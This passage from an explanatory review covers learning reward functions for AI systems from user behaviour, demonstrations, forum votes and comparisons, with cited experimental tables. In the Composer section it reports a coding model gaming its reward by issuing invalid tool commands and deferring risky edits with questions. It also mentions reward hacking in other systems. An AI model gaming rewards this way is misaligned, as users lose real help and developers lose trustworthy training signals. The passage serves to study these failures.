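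Jin and colleagues turned these messages into comparison data. A language model rewrote the original answer using the user's feedback, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite. They also tried a second method, in which the model wrote 64 answers to a request and a reward model picked the best and the worst, using a summary of what the user had seemed to like in past conversations. For each method they trained another model in nearly the same way but without the information from users:

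| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Reward model without a summary of the user | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Reward model with a summary of the user | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

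AI judges produced all of these figures. For the first column, the judge used each user's earlier conversations to estimate which answer that user would have preferred. The other two columns show results from standard tests of how well a model follows instructions. Ten people who compared answers preferred the two models trained with information from users to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time.

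The gains over the original model are large, but most of them don't come from the information users revealed. That information added at most about one percentage point on the standard tests. It helped more with serving individual users, adding three to six points. This is an advantage of behaviour data, because hired judges can't say what a stranger likes.

Unfiltered conversations were of little use. Training on every rewrite raised scores by only about 3 points, compared with about 18 to 23 when reward models were used to remove the bad ones. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

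Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without a reward model or any labels. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that he asked for yes or no only. The method then has the same model reconsider its reply as if it had known about the complaint, and compares the probability of each word, or *token*, before and after:

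score of a token = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the probability of the unnecessary words falls from 0.6 to 0.15, their score is ln(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes them less likely. An irrelevant follow-up should hardly change the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%. Most other scores rose slightly or stayed the same, except Qwen3-4B's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts, which fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. They also prove that the method maximises the user's hidden reward function, but only under idealised assumptions about how users respond. The method still needs a model of user behaviour, and it uses the one that the language model has already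 learned from text.

Code offers stricter evidence, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains its model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can release a new version every five hours. When they tested the method on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

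The model also found two ways to earn reward without helping anyone. The developers discarded examples in which the model gave a tool an invalid command, so it learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are harder to hide from real users than from a simulation. This is plausible when users can see that the work hasn't been done, but it would not have helped the people in the booking example.

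Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much it matters what users can see. Each day a small language model worked on tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that seemed, from the users' reactions, to have gone well. In an online shopping task, where users knew whether they had got the right product, one version of the system counted polite remarks about failures as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. After that, results slowly got worse, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce.

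In a customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the system had done what they asked. The same careful version interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. A better model of politeness would not have solved this problem, because the customers were sincerely grateful.

### When the system changes its own evidence

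The earlier calculations about the commuter's trips assumed that each choice was independent evidence of what she wants. That assumption fails for Google Maps, because it guides the drivers it learns from. It also fails for a feed, which many times an hour guides the users it learns from.

Suppose a video app shows the commuter one cooking video and one politics video, and she watches both. The app then chooses the topic of each new video at random, with probability proportional to how often she has already watched that topic. She likes both topics equally and watches whatever appears. After 1,000 more videos, there is a 50% chance that one topic makes up more than three quarters of her viewing history. If she had picked the topics herself by tossing a coin, each would almost certainly make up between 45% and 55%.

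An observer who treated the 1,000 views as independent choices would be almost certain that she preferred whichever topic happened to get ahead early. Another million views would not correct his mistake, because each topic's share of the views settles at a stable level instead of returning to a half. He could avoid the mistake if the app also recorded what it had shown her, since she watched every video it showed her on either topic. Showing her some videos at random would also help.

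These remedies don't work if the videos change what she likes. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes maximising clicks both as learning what people want and as "modifying people to be more predictable". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a video site that persuades a viewer to adopt strong political opinions. The site can then predict more easily which videos she will watch next, so it can get more viewing time by changing her preferences than by learning what she already liked.

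There is now good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. Science Media Centre Spain, in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), reports that nearly 5,000 people took part and that switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

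This doesn't confirm all of Russell's claim, because the experiment measured people's opinions, not how predictable they became. The effect may depend on the platform. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that found that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side.

But if the effect on X persists after the algorithm is gone, a company can't recover its users' original preferences by switching the algorithm off and watching what they do. It would have to compare them with people who had never used the algorithmic feed, and the algorithm might have affected even those people's behaviour. Milli and colleagues point out that an engagement-based algorithm also influences what people post, and those posts then appear in the chronological feed.

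## Can a reward for language models be learned from human writing?

Language models already learn from a vast amount of recorded behaviour. Most text on the internet exists because somebody chose to write it, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, developers train the model to predict each token of this text from the tokens before it. According to the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 used more than 15 trillion tokens. If each of the 26 million curated pairs that Liu and colleagues assembled contained 1,000 tokens, the pretraining text would still be more than 500 times as large.

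Text also avoids some of the problems with trips and videos. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next token. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the transitions are therefore known and certain, so nobody has to estimate them or decide what counts as an action. But the text leaves out much of the writer's situation, such as what she knew and whether she was joking.

Pretraining is a form of behavioural cloning, so it gives no explicit score for whether people should have written what they did.

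### Does a predictor already contain a reward?

Some researchers argue that a reward is hidden in the predictor. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that IRL can extract one from any language model trained in the standard way. A language model computes a number for every possible next token, and then turns these numbers into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1. If the writers were Boltzmann-rational, the numbers can serve as their Q-values, and the reward for choosing token a after text s is:

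r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ln Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b))

Here s′ is the text with the new token added. When we sum the reward over a whole answer, most of the terms cancel, leaving the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore ranks answers by how likely people are to write them.

The proof assumes that the training text is nearly optimal behaviour by experts, which is a poor description of the internet. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer some question repeat a popular myth and 30% correct it. The myth's score is then higher than the correction's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More text of the same kind would only make the estimate of that difference more precise, just as more trips made the observer more certain that the commuter preferred the bus.

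Using only good writing does not fully solve the problem. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines a reward based on a specialist model, fine-tuned on high-quality text from one field. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the specialist, which pushes the system towards trivial text. Suppose good novelists continue a sentence with "walked" 30% of the time and with each of seven livelier verbs 10% of the time. A model trained to predict their writing copies that mixture, but a system that maximises log-probability writes "walked" every time. The paper's correction combines the specialist's probabilities with those of a general model.

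### Telling the demonstrator's answers from the model's

Most attempts to apply IRL to language models start instead from a fairly small set of good answers, which they treat as expert behaviour. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and usually train the model to imitate those answers first.
2. The model writes its own answers to the same prompts.
3. The developers train a reward model to score each demonstrated answer above the model's answer. They can use the Bradley-Terry formula, as if somebody had compared the two and preferred the demonstration.
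4. They train the language model on this reward, with the usual penalty for drift.
5. They return to step 2 with the improved model.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes TextGAIL, an earlier system that used a similar method. It alternated between training a text generator and training a second network to tell the generator's output from human writing.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, derive the procedure from maximum likelihood. They look for the reward function under which the best model would be most likely to produce the demonstrations. For a given reward r, the best model under the drift penalty gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to:

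π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y))

where π_ref is the model before this training. To improve the fit, the developers raise the reward of answers that are more common among the demonstrations and lower the reward of answers that are more common in the model's output. Google's route planner learns its rewards in much the same way.

If the fit were perfect, the reward would equal ln(π_E / π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π_E and π_ref are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the starting model give the answer. An answer that the demonstrator gives four times as often as the model gets a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.4. The bonus is the same whether she gives the answer because it is helpful or because she shares a common misconception. The method assumes that the differences between her answers and the model's are improvements.

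Plain imitation makes a similar assumption, but learning a reward can help the model keep more of what it learned in pretraining. Li, Zeng and colleagues illustrate this in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* with a model that initially gives three answers equally often. If the only demonstration is the third answer, imitation eventually raises its probability to 100%. IRL with a limited reward raises it less, for example to 79% if the reward can be at most 2 and the drift penalty has a weight of 1. The other two answers keep about 11% each.

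Their other test used pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained models on only the preferred answers, then checked which answer in each unseen pair the models assigned higher probability. On average, the imitating model assigned higher probability to the rejected answers, while the models trained by IRL assigned it to the preferred ones. The IRL models had also learned from their own weaker answers, which seems to have helped them tell better answers from worse ones.

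### Does the reward learn quality or authorship?

A reward model can succeed at step 3 without learning anything about quality. If the demonstrator uses bullet points and the language model doesn't, the reward model only needs to detect bullet points. Training the language model on this reward will then make it add bullet points to bad answers too.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *InverseRLignment* that this risk is high because the demonstrator usually writes differently from the model. Particular verbs or formats may distinguish her text from the model's more reliably than the quality of her advice does. Ordinary comparisons avoid this problem because the better and worse answers typically come from the same model.

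Their solution leaves the demonstrations out of the reward model's training. They first train the language model to imitate the demonstrations, then train the reward model to distinguish the language model's answers after this training from its answers before. Both sets of answers come from the same underlying model, so the reward model should mostly learn what imitation changed. In their tests, this worked better than training the reward model on the demonstrations directly. It would not remove a bad habit that the language model had copied from the demonstrator.

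Two later papers show that the danger is real. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking in a chatbot rewarded for answers that a classifier labelled as human. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds the opposite error in AI judges, which underrate expert human writing relative to fluent text from language models. This bias also makes rewards learned from human writing harder to evaluate, since most researchers in this area use AI judges.

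### Do these rewards match ones trained on comparisons?

Sun and van der Schaar made the most direct comparison. They used prompts from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations, 25,600 for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task. A small language model, already trained to imitate GPT-4, then wrote several answers to each test prompt, and a reward model picked the best. GPT-4 compared the picks of their demonstration-based reward with those of a reward trained on people's comparisons:

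| Task | Demonstration-based reward wins | Tie | Comparison-based reward wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The demonstration-based reward was clearly ahead on one task and slightly behind on the other. But the test favoured it, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on people's preferences, so comparisons had already shaped the demonstrations.

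Li and colleagues did not test their method against a reward trained on comparisons. They used one to select 10,000 of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF as demonstrations, and used it again to judge the results. Their method beat plain imitation of those answers. In another experiment, with 50,000 examples from a collection of dialogues called UltraChat, the best version of their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests from 59.5% to 61.0%. An earlier method called SPIN, which also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers, did equally well. The tests cover subjects such as mathematics and common sense, so they show little about whether the model had learned what people want.

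Zeng and colleagues tested the reward itself. They trained it on UltraChat and then used RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before IRL | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| After one round | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| After two rounds | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

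The improvement on ordinary chat is impressive for a reward model trained without human comparisons. On safety, however, the model ended up no better than chance, possibly because the demonstrations contained too few refusals of dangerous requests. A reward model can only learn differences that its examples contain. Zeng and colleagues compared their method only with others that use demonstrations alone, so these results don't show whether it matches a reward trained on comparisons.

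Their second experiment comes closer to showing this, though its demonstrations also depend on comparisons. The demonstrations were 10,000 summaries of online posts, written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with RLHF. A 1-billion-parameter model learned from these summaries. A GPT-4 judge preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after imitation alone, and 33% of the time after IRL. The smaller model had learned some of the preferences trained into the larger one, but it was still well behind.

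### A reward with eight readable features

A reward model that takes whole answers as input can use shortcuts that nobody notices. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), makes such shortcuts easier to find by giving the reward model only eight numbers about each answer: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers describing the mixture of topics, and the answer's length. A simple statistical formula combines these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that an answer is a demonstration, and the reward is ln D.

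Despite the paper's title, AI models wrote the demonstrations. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for an adult and once for a child. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with a separate reward for each audience. Another AI model judged its answers against those of the original Qwen:

| Training | Demonstrations | Wins against the original model |
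|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 500 | 57.9% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 500 | 65.5% |
| PARED alone | 4,000 | 72.1% |
| Imitation | 4,000 | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 4,000 | 73.8% |
| Imitation, then direct preference optimization | 4,000 | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 4,000 | 85.8% |

PARED did better than imitation with both amounts of data. Its lead over direct preference optimization is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap. Direct preference optimization was trained on pairs of a demonstration and a model answer, rather than on people's comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues therefore did not test whether PARED matches a reward trained on people's comparisons, although HH-RLHF contains them.

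Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after imitation made Qwen worse, which suggests that the reward model had learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to combine the eight numbers. But when another language model, Gemma 3-4B, was trained with this simpler reward, it beat the original model in 75.9% of comparisons, compared with 61.8% when trained with PARED. Both rewards took much of their information about quality from the AI model that supplied the two scores. Without those scores, a reward model would have had to learn from the demonstrations what makes an answer helpful.

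The experiment also shows how quickly a reward of this kind can go wrong. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the reward model initially learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. When the researchers kept this reward fixed, Qwen's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The reward model then usually rated them more likely to be demonstrations than the real ones, and the win rate after imitation was only 58.1%. When they instead kept retraining the reward model on Qwen's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. Leaving length out of the formula also worked, with win rates of about 84% whether or not they retrained the reward model.

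Retraining has a drawback that the win rates do not measure. A reward function was attractive partly because it could stay useful when a copied policy no longer was, as when a tram line opens. PARED's reward depends on the model it is correcting, and its signal weakens as the model's answers become more like the demonstrations. If the two sets matched on all the terms in the formula, the best classifier would give every answer the same score. The final reward would then contain no information about what the demonstrator wanted, even though it had helped to produce a good imitation.

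A reward model can also be better at recognising a demonstration than at recognising a good answer. In a separate test, PARED's reward model ranked a GPT-5.1 answer above one from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random one only 58% of the time, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

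### Have these methods used the abundant data?

In these experiments, behaviour was the scarcer kind of data. The researchers used between 500 and about 50,000 demonstrations for each task, while developers have millions of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues warn that demonstrations by human experts may be scarce. Sun and van der Schaar argue that many organisations already have suitable records, such as doctors' prescriptions and conversations between experienced support staff and customers, but their experiments did not use any.

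The demonstrations were also mostly answers from AI models, often ones trained on human preferences. IRL can evidently pass on some of what those models learned, which is useful to a developer who can get a strong model's answers but not the comparisons used to train it. But this result is weak evidence that IRL could learn the same things from what people write for their own reasons.

*Aligning Autoresearch* comes closer to using an existing supply of data. Its reward learns to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above text from current models. Nobody has to label these texts for the purpose, but the method still benefits from human judgments, because reviewers and prize juries have already compared many of the texts with weaker work. In one experiment, the researchers trained the writing model and the system that sets its scoring criteria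 at the same time, and the difference in score between human and machine text collapsed. The model may have learned to write as well as the experts, or only to satisfy the criteria.

*GLARE* (2026) uses human behaviour without selecting for excellence. Its reward model learns to distinguish what people actually said next in a meeting from a language model's guesses, and the language model trains on that reward. This makes sense for a system that forecasts meetings, but an assistant that advises people in meetings would also be rewarded for interruptions and bad ideas.

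The most ambitious proposal is *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), which would learn a reward from a fixed collection of expert data without training a policy at the same time. Developers could then use the vast amount of unlabelled video and text, and reuse the reward for other systems. The reward would score how closely something resembles the expert data. However, the method would still need people's judgments, because people would write rules to filter the data, and experts would correct mistakes found by searching for flaws in the reward. The paper includes no language-model experiment to show how many judgments this would take.

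### Votes on online forums

Forum users write answers and also vote on each other's. They usually upvote to thank someone or to agree, but the votes on two answers to the same question can serve as a comparison. Forums therefore produce something close to comparison data as a by-product, on a scale that hired judges could hardly match.

*WorldPM* (2025) collects such data from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each question, the researchers pick two answers at random and treat the one with the higher score, upvotes minus downvotes, as preferred. A question with 20 answers can provide up to 190 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because the same votes count in many of them.

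Votes have an important advantage over the demonstrations in the earlier experiments. On a forum where people write all the answers, a reward model can't distinguish better answers from worse ones by detecting machine-written text. It has to rely on some other difference, plausibly quality.

The size of the gap in votes also matters. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which *VPO* (2024) uses as an example, records posts, their comments and each comment's votes. If one comment has far more votes than three others with similar totals, a person would probably think the first is much better and the other three are about equally good. Recording only which comment won each comparison leaves this information out, so *VPO* uses both comments' vote counts to estimate how likely people are to prefer one over the other.

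A simple version of this idea treats each vote as a choice between the two answers and starts with every probability equally likely. A 3-to-1 vote then gives an estimate of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, while 300 to 100 gives 75% and 52 to 48 gives 52%. In the plain list, all three would count as equally clear wins.

But voters do not really choose between two answers, because they may never scroll down to the second one, just as the shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one in ten of the people who see each answer upvotes it. If 5,000 people see the first answer and 1,000 see the second, the first will get about 500 upvotes and the second about 100. An observer who ignores how many people saw each answer will think readers strongly prefer the first.

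Such errors would cancel out across many questions if early answers were no different from late ones. But people who answer first often spend less time writing, so their answers may tend to be shorter, and a reward model would then learn to favour short answers. One remedy is to keep only the pairs in which the later answer has more votes, since it can't have got them by being posted first. This discards a lot of data, but a forum with millions of questions would still have enough left.

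Even with this remedy, an upvote may mean that an answer is correct, funny or on the voter's side, and the button records all three in the same way. The votes also come only from people who use that forum. If the commuter asked a cycling forum whether to cycle in the rain, the most popular answer would probably assume that she should and recommend better waterproofs.

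## Does combining behaviour with comparisons work better than either?

The commuter makes many trips, but her bus habit biases what they show about her preferences. Her answers are less biased, but someone has to collect them. An observer who uses both can learn from a few answers how far her trips depart from her preferences, then use the trips to infer preferences nobody has asked her about.

### One reward function, two behaviour models

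The observer assumes that the same reward function R lies behind what she does and what she says. He multiplies the probability of her n recorded trips by the probability of her m answers:

P(trips, answers | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_n | s_n, R) × P(c₁ | R) × … × P(c_m | R)

This is a *joint likelihood*, and he looks for the R that makes it as high as possible. Each kind of evidence keeps its own behaviour model and its own noise level. For the commuter:

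log-odds of cycling on a trip = β_trip × Δ − h

log-odds of choosing cycling in an answer = β_answer × Δ

Here h is her bus habit, and Δ is how much better cycling is for her than the bus. Only Δ appears in both lines.

The idea comes from research on travel demand. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa pooled revealed and stated preferences in one model, with a separate scale for each source. The scale corresponds to β. People's survey answers may be more consistent or less consistent than their travel choices, and in a Boltzmann model with a single β for both sources, that difference would look like a difference in taste.

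The observer can find the scale by comparing the two sources. Suppose each extra minute of travel lowers an option's log-odds by 0.06 in the commuter's answers and 0.03 in her trips, while each extra dollar lowers them by 0.30 in her answers and 0.15 in her trips. A minute is worth 20 cents to her in both sources, so one reward function fits both, with β_trip half as large as β_answer. If each extra dollar had instead lowered the log-odds by 0.30 in her trips, a minute would be worth only 10 cents there. No choice of scale could remove that conflict, and the observer would know that at least one of his behaviour models was wrong.

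### Correcting fifty routes with 400 answers

Let both βs be 1 again. From 10,000 trips on dry mornings with a 50% chance of rain later, the observer estimates her log-odds of cycling at −0.30, with a standard error of 0.020. From 400 answers he gets 0.50, with a standard error of 0.103. The difference is the habit:

h = 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.020² + 0.103²) ≈ 0.105

The trips have taught him nothing new about Δ for this choice, because he needed the answers to interpret them. But suppose he also has 10,000 trips for each of fifty pairs of routes, each a bus route and a cycle route between the same two places. Nobody travels that much, so the trips would have to come from many people who share her tastes and habit. If the same habit affects all fifty pairs, he can add 0.80 to every estimate, which reduces the typical squared error from 0.64 to about 0.011. He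 would need nearly 400 answers for each pair to do as well from answers alone.

If her habit differs from pair to pair, the 400 answers correct for only one of those habits. He then needs about 20,000 answers and loses most of the advantage of having so many trips. He could still learn from the trips how her choices respond to the forecast on each route, as long as each habit is equally strong in all weather.

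Real habits are probably somewhere in between. Suppose they average 0.8 but vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3. The observer could spread his 400 answers over the fifty pairs, eight to each, and use them to estimate the average habit. He would then know each Δ to within about 0.3. Without the trips, he would need about 2,400 answers for the same precision, six times as many.

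All of this depends on including the habit term, h. If he leaves it out and pools the 10,000 trips with the 400 answers, his estimate of Δ is −0.27. The answers barely change that estimate, and he would do better to use them alone. Giving the trips their own noise level does not fix the problem. For this one forecast, the best fit would make her almost indifferent, with the bus very slightly ahead, and extremely consistent when she travels.

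He also has to decide which source to correct. He can tell from the data only that her trips and her answers differ by 0.8. If she exaggerates her love of cycling by 0.8 when asked, her trips were right and the "habit" is an error in the survey. If she exaggerates by 0.2, her habit is only 0.6, and adding 0.8 will make all fifty estimates 0.2 too high. Armstrong and Mindermann would call putting h in the line for trips a normative assumption, and more data of either kind would not test it.

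### Robots that watch first and then ask

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used the joint likelihood to teach robots. A person first demonstrates the task, and Bayesian IRL turns the demonstrations into a rough prior. The robot then shows several movements, the person picks the best, and the robot updates its estimate and chooses the next question. It stops when the next answer is likely to be worth less than the effort of giving it.

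Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before questions. The robot gains nothing by delaying a demonstration, because the demonstration does not depend on what the robot has already learned. Questions are more useful afterwards, when the robot can choose them to address what the demonstrations left uncertain.

A good question must also be one that a person can answer. Suppose we know that the owner of a self-driving car wants it to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would divide the possibilities in half, but she could not tell the two apart. The researchers' method therefore favours questions that people are likely to answer confidently.

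In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, the combination learned people's rewards more efficiently than demonstrations or questions alone. Palan (2019) had already reported in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that an earlier version of the combination was significantly more efficient than a standard method that only asks questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues that suggests people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Like the bus habit, this is a systematic gap between behaviour and preference, so a noise level cannot represent it. The comparison questions can correct it here because there are few demonstrations. A prior built from a million such demonstrations would be much harder to shift.

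### What demonstrations added in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons and tested the effect of removing each. An expert game tester demonstrated nine games, often for only a few episodes each. The system first learned to imitate these demonstrations. It then trained a reward model on up to 6,800 comparisons per game between short clips of its own play, and improved its policy with reinforcement learning. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons.

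Without comparisons, the system could only imitate the demonstrations, and it did worse than the full system in every game except Private Eye. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the system to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations.

Without demonstrations, the system made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Hero, more comparisons did not help it. In Qbert, it did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. One demonstrated episode was usually enough for a clear improvement, and the benefit soon levelled off. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they made performance worse because the expert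 played rather badly. Overall, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

This advantage is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that demonstrations help a model learn preferences. In the basic version, the reward model never learned from the demonstrations. The demonstrations taught the agent to reach parts of the game that were worth comparing, because a person who sees only clips of an agent stuck in the first room can't give it much feedback about the rest.

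Another version did use the demonstrations as evidence about the reward. It paired clips of the expert with clips of the agent's early play and automatically labelled the expert's as better. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploring is hard, and made little difference in most other games. It hurt in Breakout because the expert didn't use the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall, so the labels trained the reward model to favour a weaker one.

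Comparisons from human contractors worked about as well as the program's in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore further.

### Joint training of language models

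Developers of chat assistants already use both sources. They train the model to imitate good answers and then apply RLHF. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simple case, this sequence adds the reward learned from comparisons to the implicit reward learned from imitation. Both rewards get the same weight, however much data went into each.

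They illustrate the problem with two equally good answers. Each appears 50 times in 100 demonstrations, but the first wins six of ten comparisons by chance. The standard sequence produces a model that gives the first answer 60% of the time, because the ten comparisons are used last and override the demonstrations. A model trained with a joint likelihood, which counts all 110 pieces of evidence together, gives the first answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time.

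The joint estimate is better here because neither source is biased and both measure the same thing. For two options, Li and colleagues' formula just adds up the counts. The same addition left the observer's estimate of the commuter's Δ at −0.27. Li and colleagues include a weight that lets developers make demonstrations count for less, but it cannot correct the bias that a habit causes.

Their method alternates between improving the language model and adjusting the reward, as IRL from demonstrations does, but it fits the reward to the comparisons as well. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 demonstrations, a separate reward model gave these average scores:

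| Training | With 5,000 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint training | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the number of comparisons helped the standard sequence much more than joint training, which suggests that the demonstrations partly substituted for comparisons in joint training. However, the methods differ in more than their data, so the table doesn't show how much each source contributed. The demonstrations were also the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, which people had chosen by comparing them with other answers, so both kinds of data in this experiment came from comparisons.

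Li and colleagues ran a fairer test of what demonstrations add, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on about 61,000 comparisons and another on the same comparisons plus 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat. Adding more than three demonstrations per comparison raised the average score on RewardBench from 71.2% to 72.6%. The gain came entirely from reasoning, which improved from 69.2% to 76.8%, while safety barely changed and both kinds of chat got slightly worse. The policy trained jointly averaged 64.8% on six standard tests, compared with 63.2% for direct preference optimization and 60.4% for SPIN.

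### LEOPARD and the choice set of a demonstration

A joint likelihood needs a probability for each demonstration, and this usually means knowing everything else the person could have done. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this with a method called LEOPARD. It compares a demonstration d only with the agent's own attempts:

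P(d is best) = exp(β R(d)) / (exp(β R(d)) + Σ exp(β R(attempt)))

The sum runs over everything the agent has tried so far. Comparisons have the same form with two clips, and each source can have its own β. The method can also use demonstrations of what not to do, which it ranks below the agent's attempts. The formula assumes that the demonstrator is better than the agent, which stops being true if the agent overtakes her, as the agents in Enduro did.

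Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs for each setting. The mixture used half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the single-source versions. In the first task, for example, it used 256 comparisons and four demonstrations in place of 512 comparisons or eight demonstrations. The scores are true rewards, with standard errors:

| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each |
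|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 |
| Ant (walking) | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The mixture had a higher average than comparisons alone on all four tasks, although only the difference in Cliff Walking is clear. Its average was higher than that of demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on the other two, but chance could explain all four of those differences. Mixing was therefore a safe choice on these tasks, but not clearly the best one.

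LEOPARD did far better than the usual sequence of IRL followed by RLHF, which scored at most 1,540 on Half Cheetah and −700 on Ant. Brown and colleagues suggest that a system trained in stages may forget what it learned only from the demonstrations. But part of the gap must come from how LEOPARD fits its reward model, since it also beat ordinary IRL on those two tasks when both had only demonstrations. LEOPARD also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use.

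Training in stages doesn't always fail. *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Bǎtrîneanu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, started RLHF from a reward learned by IRL on two simple control tasks. The results were promising but depended heavily on the demonstrations and the task.

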